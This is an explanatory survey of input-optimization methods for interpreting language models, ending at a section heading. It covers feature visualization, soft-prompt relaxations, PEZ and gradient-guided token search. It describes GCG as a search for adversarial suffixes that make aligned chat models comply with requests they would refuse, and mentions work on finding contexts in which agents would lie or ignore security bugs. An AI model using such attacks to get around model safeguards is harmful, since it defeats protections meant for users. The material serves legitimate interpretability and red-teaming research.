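# Optimizing inputs to explain models when the inputs are text, structured data or actions

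## Optimizing an input to see what a model responds to

Input optimization is a way of studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that gives a chosen score its highest value. The score can be any number that a researcher is able to compute from the network, such as the strength with which one internal unit fires or the probability of a particular answer. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout, and only the input changes. For an input x and a score f(x), the search is for

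x* = arg max f(x),

meaning the x at which f(x) is largest. When the score is the activation (the output value) of some internal part of the network, researchers call the search feature visualization, activation maximization or dreaming. The three names mean the same thing. Neuroscientists had done something similar with animals: Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare the method with the 1950s experiments in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at certain angles.

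### Gradient ascent on pixels

An image is a grid of numbers, and each number can rise or fall by as little as one likes. A single backward pass through the network (the calculation that training uses to adjust weights) gives the gradient: for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple ε of the gradient to the image,

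x ← x + ε ∂f(x)/∂x,

and repeats the step, usually starting from random noise, until the score stops rising.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Their networks were tiny by later standards and were trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm (overall intensity) of the training images, since a more intense image could by itself raise a unit's activation. They ran the search for each unit from nine random starting images and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some units in the third layer of the digit networks produced shapes like half-formed digits, and some units trained on natural scenes produced corners. On 20 × 20 patches, though, the search no longer led to a single pattern,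 and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method might have worked earlier only because the data were simple.

On larger networks, plain gradient ascent mostly ends in noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" and in which a person sees nothing recognizable. The usual cure is a regularizer, a penalty R(x) for looking unlike a photograph, which changes the search to

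x* = arg max [f(x) − R(x)].

R may penalize extreme pixel values or the total variation, which is the summed difference between neighbouring pixels. Other regularizers alter the image itself. Blurring it slightly at each step removes fine noise, and randomly shifting, rotating or resizing it favours patterns that still score well after these changes. The strongest option is to produce the image with an image generator and search over the generator's settings.

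In *Inceptionism*, the Google post behind the DeepDream pictures, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and adjusted the image so that a network would classify it as "banana". This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without one. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird.

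Two years later Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made clear pictures for units throughout GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They took 2,560 gradient steps per image, randomly shifting it by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5% and rotating it by up to 5 degrees. They also optimized the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which slowed the buildup of fine noise. One unit seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images for it that also had to differ from one another, some had fur but no eyes, so the unit probably detected fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggested to them that single neurons are often the wrong thing to interpret.

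That work is now old, but its equations are still used. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states the same objective and update, and *SALVE* (2025) applies them to features that a second network extracts from an image model, still with total variation and random transformations. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead sample from an image generator, because they find that optimized images still tend to differ from natural ones.

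### What an optimized input adds to real examples

An alternative to optimizing an input is to run a large collection of real inputs through the network and look at those that score highest. For language models, looking at these dataset examples is still the standard method. The examples are realistic by definition and show what activates a unit moderately as well as very strongly, but they can also mislead badly.

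In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with the dates of events, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions would have found a clear pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron. Across four collections of text, the neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

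An optimizer is not limited to a fixed collection of examples, which helps most with rare triggers. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, that fires for phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Optimizing the input revealed that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates the neuron, and that "i.e. for example" activates it more than either phrase alone. Finding these triggers by scanning real text would require a very large collection.

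Optimization can also separate features that occur together. If a unit fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that photograph which of the two matters. Nguyen and colleagues optimized images until a captioning network produced the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the caption still mentioned one. The same problem occurs in text. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) gives the example of a concept that appears mostly in one language in the searched corpus, which makes it hard to tell the concept from the language. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature whose top real examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but optimized text about famous people of the past activated it more strongly.

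Cardoso and colleagues also count causal evidence as an advantage, since an optimized input demonstrably produces the activation. A real sentence produces its activation too, but its writer included many things for other reasons, while the optimizer kept changes because they raised the score. Even so, the result proves only that the whole input produces the activation. Finding out which part is responsible takes a further edit, like erasing the bird.

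The main weakness is that the search finds only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B reacts almost exclusively to example-phrases at activations above 5, but many other prompts activate it more weakly, and an optimized prompt would never reveal them. Which method takes less computation depends on how many neurons are being studied. One scan of a corpus serves thousands of neurons at once, whereas each optimization run serves one neuron and took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. It makes sense to use both methods, as Olah and colleagues did when they checked their fur detector against real photographs and found among them a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

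### From pixels to tokens

Thompson and colleagues looked for a prompt that would make Pythia-12B write "dog". This example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

A language model's input and output are made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. "Dog" is one token, while a rare word may take several. A token can be represented as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix picks out one row, called the token's embedding. The model's computation on the token starts from this list of numbers, which has 5,120 entries in Pythia-12B.

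At its output, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. "Dog" is the most likely next token when its logit is higher than all the others, so Thompson and colleagues used the logit of "dog" minus the highest other logit as their score. Raw logits were already known from work on images to have an advantage over probabilities, because the easiest way to raise the probability of one answer is often to make the rival answers less likely.

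Cross-entropy measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A low value means that the text is fluent, or sometimes just repetitive. Twelve-token stretches of the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

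The model's layers lie between the embeddings and the logits. A neuron is a single number that a layer computes, and it may rise both for "dog" and for something unrelated. To get units that mix fewer unrelated concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations through a much wider layer in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of the wide layer is an SAE latent, which ideally stands for one concept, such as dogs.

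White-box access lets someone inspect a model's weights and activations, so they can read that dog latent and compute gradients. Someone with black-box access sees only the model's outputs and can learn how it responds to dogs only by trying prompts.

### Why text and agents are harder

Optimization can change a pixel's value from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". A vector halfway between their embeddings is easy to compute, but it doesn't correspond to any text, and replacing it with the nearest real token can lose much of the activation gained during optimization. The gradient can still be computed, but it describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change.

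The space of possible prompts is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶, prompts of twelve tokens, and about 600,000 of them differ from a given prompt in a single token. With their published settings, Thompson and colleagues tested roughly 77,000 candidates in a whole run. A search that changes one token at a time also gets stuck in local optima, which are inputs that no single permitted change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere. This typically happens when the improvement would be a word made of two tokens, because swapping in either token alone produces nonsense. Graham and colleagues describe passwords of several tokens for which the score gives the search no direction until the complete password appears.

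Most high-scoring strings are also not language. Fluent text makes up a very small part of the space of prompts, and f(x) does not favour it. In the search for "dog", the prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" gave "dog" a lead of 0.97 over the runner-up, with a cross-entropy of about 4.5, which is within the ordinary range. The highest lead, 4.62, came from a jumble that began "canine reading Bh triv" and had a cross-entropy of about 9.8. Such a string is hard to interpret and unlikely to appear when people use the model. Unregularized images have the same problem. The remedy for both is a penalty on the score, based on total variation for images and cross-entropy for text.

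Agents add a difficulty of another kind. An agent is a model that acts in an environment: it reads an observation such as a web page, takes an action, and then reads a new observation that depends on what it did. One complete run, with all its observations and actions, is a rollout. The input x is now the situation in which the agent starts, or some part of it, and the score R belongs to the whole rollout τ. Two rollouts from the same start can differ by chance, so the search has to maximize an average,

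J(x) = E[R(τ) | x].

A website or a command line is usually not differentiable, so full access to the agent's weights is not enough to calculate how J would change with x. Each estimate of J requires one or more complete rollouts.

### Activations, outputs and behaviours as targets

How much a score helps the search depends heavily on what it measures. An internal activation, such as that of the dog latent, is the most convenient target because it has a gradient and often rises for text that is only partly right. But someone must already know which activation matters.

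When the target is a specified output, such as the token "dog", it is easy to check whether the search succeeded. But the search may produce that output in an unintended way. Thompson and colleagues had to reject every prompt containing the letters "dog", because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word. Graham and colleagues used a story in which economists assess a politician's healthcare plan, and searched for a changed sentence that would make "rash" a more likely verdict than "sound". The search introduced shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

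The hardest target is a behaviour with no fixed wording, because a judge (a person, a program or another model) has to decide whether it occurred. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, pose this problem for agents. An agent behaves well in one context but would lie, or ignore a security bug, in some related context, and the task is to find that bad context. Black-box access is enough to confirm a candidate, since the judge only needs to see the outputs. Irving and colleagues expect that finding one will take white-box methods, and in January 2025 they wrote that none of the approaches they had in mind worked yet. If the judge answers only yes or no, the search can't measure its progress before it succeeds, so researchers often optimize for a specified output that goes with the behaviour instead. The judge also has no settled standard for what counts as a bad context.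 A jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into bad output, can succeed against a model that is not misbehaving in any interesting sense, and Irving and colleagues concede that it is hard to define bad contexts in a way that excludes jailbreaks.

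## Treating tokens as continuous vectors and converting back

A token's embedding is a list of numbers, as an image is, so one family of methods runs gradient ascent on those numbers as if they were pixels, then looks for real tokens to replace the optimized vectors. The ascent is easy, and the variants differ mainly in how they try to preserve the increase in the objective when converting back to text.

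### Free vectors and the nearest token

The simplest variant puts freely chosen vectors e₁, …, e_T where the embeddings of T tokens would stand. Such a sequence is a soft prompt. After the last step of gradient ascent, a projection replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest:

tokenᵢ = arg min over v of ‖eᵢ − E_v‖,

where E_v is the embedding of token v. Some researchers compare directions instead of distances, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

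Gradient ascent does not favour vectors close to a token. Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings, a vocabulary of three tokens and a one-token prompt, and the score is f(x, y) = 10 − x² − 9y². Gradient ascent ends at (0, 0), which lies between the tokens and scores 10.

| Token | Embedding | Distance from (0, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| dog | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 |
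| tea | (−1, −2) | 2.24 | −27 |

The projection returns "cat", although "dog" scores far better. Moving vertically away from the best point worsens the score nine times as much as moving the same distance horizontally, but the projection is based only on distance.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room between tokens. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) optimized free vectors for neurons in two small networks. The vectors' average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.24.

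### Probabilities over tokens

A second variant gives each position one adjustable number per token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities p_v, and the model receives the weighted average Σ p_v E_v instead of a single token's embedding E_v. This average lies between the token embeddings but may not resemble any of them. In the example, 4/7 "cat", 1/7 "dog" and 2/7 "tea" average to (0, 0). That input scores 10, and choosing the token with the highest probability again gives "cat".

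The Gumbel-softmax trick pushes the blend towards a single token. For every token it draws a random number u_v between 0 and 1, computes the noise g_v = −log(−log u_v), and uses the weights

p̃_v = exp((log p_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_w exp((log p_w + g_w)/τ).

The token with the largest weight is then a random draw from p. Because the formula is smooth, the gradient can pass back through it to the adjustable numbers. Lowering the temperature τ makes the largest weight dominate more. If log p_v + g_v is 1 higher for one token than for another, the first gets 2.7 times the weight at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times the weight at τ = 0.1. A search usually starts at a high temperature, to try blends of tokens, and gradually lowers it to end close to real text.

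Poerner and colleagues tested the Gumbel-softmax trick on Imaginet, a pair of recurrent networks trained on 566,435 image captions. One network predicts the next word and the other predicts visual features of the pictured scene. For 160 randomly chosen output neurons, they compared optimized five-word inputs with the five-word stretches of a corpus that activated each neuron most. Free vectors and plain softmax did worse than the corpus search, but Gumbel-softmax did better. For one food neuron, the corpus search found "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4, and the optimizer found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.5. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the corpus example was only about horses, while the optimized input mixed horses with motorcycles. Poerner and colleagues assumed that a higher activation makes a better explanation, which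 is debatable because it's hard to say what "fangs" explains about a food neuron.

The success did not carry over to BERT, a much larger network. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, used the same trick and started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, but the search could not reliably recover its starting activation. To find out why, they let the search change only one word. In one case the best replacement was "hands", but the blend gave it very little weight, and as the temperature fell the search could no longer return to it. The search narrowed to three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded to "for" but hardly at all to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient gave little guidance toward "for".

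Matching the activations of a whole layer worked better. They recorded these activations for a known sentence, then started from random words and searched for an input that reproduced them. This recovered much of the sentence, especially from early layers, and some of the errors were near-synonyms, such as "venues" for "sites". It probably worked better because a whole layer provides hundreds of numbers to match at every position, so even a partly correct sentence improves the score.

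Relaxation also works well when the search starts close to its goal. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) began with probabilities concentrated on the tokens of a real text. They optimized these probabilities until a classifier gave the wrong answer, while penalizing poor fluency and changes in meaning. They then sampled up to 100 complete texts from the probabilities and tested each one on the classifier, so they judged success on actual tokens rather than blends of them. On news articles, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

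Some of these successes are doubtful. In one, "no assigned value" became "varying assigned value", which arguably changes the correct answer too. Guo and colleagues also noticed that converting tokens to text and back can change them. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" print as "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and they measured accuracy after re-tokenizing the text.

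### PEZ: gradients from real tokens

Projecting only at the end means that the search ignores real tokens until it is over. Projecting after every step can trap the search at one token. Suppose the search in the two-dimensional example starts at "cat", which is at (0, 1), with a step size of 0.05. The gradient there is (0, −18), so the first step leads to (0, 0.1). The nearest token is still "cat", so the projection moves the vector back to (0, 1), and the search repeats this forever.

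PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoids both faults by keeping two versions of the prompt. In each step it

1. finds the nearest token embedding P′ for each continuous vector P,
2. runs the model on P′ and computes the gradient there,
3. applies that gradient to P: P ← P + ε ∂f(P′)/∂P′.

Updates too small to change the token on their own now add up in P until a different token is nearest. In the example, PEZ alternates between "cat" and "tea" before reaching "dog" at the fourteenth update. The fifteenth update moves it off "dog", so it helps to keep the best token tested so far.

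Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find prompts that help GPT-2 Large tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy was 80.8% with no learned prompt, about 88% with PEZ and 93.4% with a soft prompt. Two methods that project after every step reached 87.6% and 88.3%, so PEZ had no real advantage on this task, though it was about two percentage points more accurate at classifying news. A text prompt can be used with other models, whereas a soft prompt fits only the embedding space it was trained in. For example, the PEZ prompts raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B from 58.7% to 72.4%. Many of the prompts made no sense, but many others were coherent, including some news prompts that contained "BBC".

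### What a soft prompt can still explain

A soft prompt shows what a model can do with its weights unchanged. GPT-2 Large can evidently separate good reviews from bad ones better than it did with any of the text prompts. In principle, the best soft prompt scores at least as high as the best text of the same length, because every text is itself a sequence of vectors. However, the search may not find the best soft prompt.

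The vectors also absorb information from the examples used to train them. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares soft prompts to a constrained form of fine-tuning (further training of the weights) rather than to clever prompting. The information absorbed can be trivial. In the paper's experiment, a soft prompt raised the accuracy of T5-small, a small language model, from 38% to 62% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so the soft prompt may only have switched the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes".

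The tokens nearest to a soft prompt's vectors do not reliably show what the prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while penalizing their distance from a chosen text. They used 62 texts, which were either instructions for unrelated tasks or random sentences. The nearest tokens matched the chosen text almost word for word on four of the tasks and somewhat less closely on the fifth, and average accuracy fell by only 0.6% to 2.3% in relative terms. With one soft prompt, the model classified news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Soft prompts whose nearest tokens correctly described the task did no better than the rest.

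This happens because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of space, and the model can behave very differently at different points in that region. In the two-dimensional example, the region of "cat" includes (0, 0), which scores 10, and (0, 2), which scores −26. Khashabi and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was smallest in the largest model they tried, so using a larger model doesn't seem to make the nearest tokens more reliable.

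Vectors optimized to activate a single neuron can activate it much more strongly than any word does, without being close to any word. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimized one unconstrained vector for each of 924 BERT neurons. The average activation was 42.5, against 1.28 for the best single word in the vocabulary. The cosine similarity between the vector and its nearest word averaged 0.124, lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

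Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words capture only about 3% of what a neuron can do and are therefore unfaithful explanations of it. The activation of 42.5 is a real property of the weights, but the results fit at least as well with the possibility that no text can produce it. In ordinary use BERT receives only the embeddings of real tokens, and training never shaped its responses to the points in between. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial, like the noisy images that unregularized gradient ascent produces. Whole sentences might exceed the 1.28 that words reached, but they did not test this. A soft prompt that makes a model give a harmful answer likewise does not show that any text would.

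Their results improved when they optimized for many neurons together. For each of 100 words, they took the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and searched for one vector that would activate all of them. The word nearest to that vector was the original one in 67% of cases, compared with none when they used 10 neurons.

### Newer ways back to text

The clearest recent progress is on well-specified problems like this, where the aim is to recover a text known to exist. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) took the last-layer activations that ten-token texts produce in GPT-2 small and recovered the tokens from left to right. For each position, they optimized a free vector, then ran the model on up to 2,000 of the nearest tokens until one reproduced the recorded activations, rather than simply taking the nearest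 token. This recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly. Doubling the optimization steps raised this to about 84%, and also allowing 10,000 candidates raised it to 97.5%. Most errors involved common tokens such as "the" and the comma, whose embeddings lie in a crowded region.

But 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which comes close to trying everything. Słowikowski and Majewski also ran an existing method that projects to a token at every step, tests that token, and rules it out if it fails. It recovered all 100 texts they gave it in about a fiftieth of the time. Frequently testing real tokens seems to matter more here than searching smoothly.

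*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which only the logits for the next token are known and all input positions must be found at once. Its algorithm, SODA, optimizes softmax probabilities at every position. It shrinks the numbers behind these probabilities towards zero after each step, regularly clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and restarts from random values if it gets stuck. At every step, it also checks whether the most probable token at each position already solves the problem. On 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens to a model with 33 million weights, SODA recovered the exact input in 79.5% of cases. A search with free vectors recovered 24.6%, PEZ 14.1%, and GCG, which swaps whole tokens, 11.8%. Softmax alone was no better than free vectors, and SODA without the shrinking recovered 20.0%.

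Better optimization narrows the gap, but only partly. SODA's success rate was 13.6% for ten-token inputs, and it recovered only 3.6% of inputs when Skapars and colleagues gave it 25 tokens of output text instead of logits. The logits supply about 50,000 numbers to match, and a perfect match certainly exists. Neither of these studies searched for the text that most activates one neuron, where the search has only one number to guide it and no guarantee that a perfect match exists.

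Another line of work leaves the soft prompt unchanged and trains a model to describe it. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained soft prompts for 539 language tasks and then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to turn each one into the written instruction for its task. On new tasks, using the translations as prompts produced answers that scored 0.22 for word overlap with the correct answers, about 32% of the soft prompts' 0.70. InSPEcT, an earlier method that inserts the soft prompt's activations into a request for a description, reached 13% of the soft prompts' score.

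The 32% may understate the translator's ability, because human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. Text of this kind may be unable to convey what the vectors do. The translator learned from descriptions of tasks, so it can name a task but not the features of the input that the soft prompt makes the model use. It can also write a fluent instruction for the wrong task. When Kongsomjit and colleagues gave it a soft prompt for grading film reviews from terrible to great, it produced an instruction to label sentences as invitations, calls for retweets or information.

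## Using gradients to choose which token to replace

A search can also use real text throughout. It starts with a prompt, replaces one token, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million possible single-token replacements, and testing each one takes a forward pass (running the model on the changed prompt). Since 2017, researchers have used the gradient to guess which few replacements are worth testing.

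### The gradient estimate

Suppose the token at some position is a, with embedding e_a, and let g be the gradient of the score f with respect to that embedding. If the embedding moves by a small amount δ, the score changes by about δ · g, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Replacing a by b moves the embedding by e_b − e_a. The gradient estimate treats this jump as if it were a small movement:

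change in f ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g.

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the slope at e_a in a straight line to e_b and leaves out any curvature in between.

All million estimates together take about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass gives g for every position at once, and multiplying each g by the embedding matrix gives e_v · g for every token v in the vocabulary.

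They can also be badly wrong. For example, suppose a prompt has one token, each embedding has two numbers, and the score is f(x, y) = 0.5x − y + y³. The current token's embedding is (1, 0), where the score is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, −1). There are two possible replacements.

| Replacement | Movement | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | +0.5 |

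The estimate has the wrong sign both times. It is accurate close to the starting point. A tenth of the way towards (0, −1), it predicts a gain of 0.05, and the true gain is 0.049. But when y reaches −1 or 1, the y³ term cancels the −y term, leaving only 0.5x. A search that relied on the estimate would choose the worse token, while two forward passes would identify the better one. Most later methods therefore use the estimate only to shortlist tokens, then choose among them by the real score.

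### From HotFlip to ARCA

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate to fool a classifier that reads news articles letter by letter and sorts them by topic. The gradient with respect to a character's one-hot vector has one entry for each character of the alphabet, and the estimate is the new character's entry minus the current character's. This gives the same number as the formula with embeddings, because an embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. In one article, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's answer from "World", at 57%, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

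HotFlip used a beam search to change several letters. After each change, the search kept the ten most promising texts, computed a new gradient for each, and added the new estimates to the earlier ones. Changing at most 10% of the characters made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. HotFlip compared possible changes by their estimates alone, so it depended on the estimates being right often enough.

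In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that would change a model's answer on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs to favour tokens that help on many of them. For each position, they used the gradient estimates to shortlist the best tokens, then compared those tokens' real scores.

A string that works on many inputs can point to a general pattern in the model's behaviour. One of the models Wallace and colleagues studied reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When they put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, the model labelled 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence had originally followed from the first as contradictions. They connect such strings to known biases in the training data.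 The result is slightly weaker evidence of a flaw than it seems, since a person might also read a sentence that starts with "nobody" as a denial.

The same search can also bring out a model's abilities. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, placed a few adjustable tokens between a film review and a blank, and searched for tokens that would make a language model fill the blank with a word that fit the review. In each step, they picked one position, shortlisted the 10 or 100 tokens with the best estimates, ran the model on each, and kept the best. The best tokens they found for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with these tokens, compared with 85.2% with their own manually written prompt and 96.7% after fine-tuning the weights.

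Shin and colleagues argue that a prompt gives a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because the weights do not change. Five tokens can also absorb much less information from the training examples than a soft prompt can. But part of the gain may come from the words that count as a positive or negative answer, which Shin and colleagues selected using labelled reviews. The handwritten prompt used only "fantastic" and "terrible".

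In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the estimate itself. Their method, ARCA, puts several random tokens in the chosen position, computes the gradient at each, and averages the results. They reasoned that a first-order estimate gets less accurate farther from the token where the gradient is computed, so an average over several tokens should describe the whole range of tokens better than the gradient at one.

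This works in the two-dimensional example. The gradient is (0.5, −1) at the current token and (0.5, 2) at both replacements, so the average over all three is (0.5, 1). The estimated changes become −1.5 for (0, −1) and +1.5 for (2, 1). They are three times too large, but their signs are right and they rank the tokens correctly. A real vocabulary is too large to average over in full, so ARCA averages over a small sample.

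Averaging also helped in practice. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a given US senator, and ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. On a harder set of three-token phrases, the rates were 58% and 29%, counting only phrases that some method produced in at least one run. The output was fixed in advance in these tests, so the averaging accounts for the difference.

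ARCA also adds the ability to optimize the prompt and the output together. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so when ARCA chooses an output token, it uses these probabilities to calculate part of the score exactly and estimates only the rest. Jones and colleagues used this to look for French words that GPT-2 continues in English, without specifying the English words. One result was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continues with "is of the poor". AutoPrompt found no such pairs.

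### GCG step by step

AutoPrompt settles on one position before it looks for candidates. GCG, or Greedy Coordinate Gradient, draws its candidates from all positions at once, and is otherwise almost the same method. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it. With 20 adjustable positions, 50,000 tokens and common settings, one step goes as follows:

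1. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all 1,000,000 single swaps.
2. At each position, the search keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these at random. Each one gives a candidate prompt that differs from the current prompt in a single token.
4. It runs the model on the 512 candidates and computes their real scores.
5. The candidate with the best score becomes the current prompt.

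So each step tests about one in 2,000 possible swaps. A run of 100 steps tests 51,200 prompts, whereas testing every swap at every step would take 100 million forward passes. In Zou and colleagues' version of the algorithm, the best candidate replaces the current prompt even if it scores lower, so it makes sense to store the best prompt found so far.

Zou and colleagues built GCG to attack chat models. Its automatic search could produce suffixes, strings added to the end of a request, that made models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Many suffixes optimized on small open models also worked on commercial ones. Much of the later work on explaining models uses the same search with a different target.

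Considering swaps at every position instead of just one had a surprisingly large effect. In one test, GCG made an open model produce a specified output in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%, with the same number of candidates per step. PEZ and the Gumbel-softmax method of Guo and colleagues never succeeded. Zou and colleagues do not explain the gap between GCG and AutoPrompt, but one likely reason is that the position AutoPrompt chooses in advance may have no helpful swap, in which case it wastes every test in that step.

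Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, used GCG for a harmless purpose, to make models give the answer stated in a passage. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answers that Apple develops macOS, even when given a passage stating that the BBC does. They added 20 tokens to the end of such passages and optimized them to make the model give the passage's answer, using the settings above and 100 steps. On a set of passages written to contradict facts the models had learned, this worked nearly every time for three models. For Gemma-2-9B the rate was 97.8%, slightly below the 99.4% achieved by the best of ten handwritten instructions.

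The tokens themselves might have encoded the answer "BBC", so Dinh Ho and colleagues changed the passages after the search. When they masked the false answer in the passage, most of the effect disappeared, and when they replaced it with a different name, the model gave that name. The suffix evidently makes the model rely on the passage. But its influence was narrow. A suffix optimized for who develops macOS did not get the model to accept what follows from the answer, such as which country the developer is based in.

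### How reliable the estimate is

Cardoso and colleagues measured the quality of the estimate on 50 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They generated new token swaps for the prompts visited during earlier GCG runs, drawing 64 from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and another 64 from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. They then recorded which swaps raised the latent's activation and those tokens' ranks under the estimate.

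Swapping in a token from near the top of the 1,024-token shortlist was hardly more likely to help than swapping in one from near the bottom, but the top ranks supplied a disproportionate share of the total gain.

The estimate is therefore noisy but still informative. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates improved the activation more often. The estimate seems to identify a promising region of the vocabulary well but rank the tokens within it poorly. It also systematically undervalues certain tokens. Many of the helpful swaps that came from the model's own predictions had some of the worst estimates, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

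Given this measurement, GCG's random draw from the shortlist looks sensible, though favouring the top ranks would probably catch more of the large gains. The shortlist leaves out tokens that the estimate undervalues, so finding them requires a second source of candidates, such as the model's predictions. The measurement covers only one model and one kind of target, and the estimate may work better or worse for others.

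It also bears on work that uses the estimate without any testing. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes how to credit single tokens of a model's answer for the reward the whole answer received during training. The exact method runs the reward model again for each token, with that token replaced by an empty placeholder, while the estimate needs only one backward pass for all the tokens. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the estimate to choose swaps in a model's written reasoning that would make the reasoning less useful for training a copy. In both cases, a ranking of single tokens by the estimate alone could be quite far from the true one.

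*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) skips the backward pass to save computation and instead predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations with a linear formula. This should help GCG less than methods that take a single gradient step, since most of GCG's computation goes into the forward passes that test candidates.

### Local optima and words of two tokens

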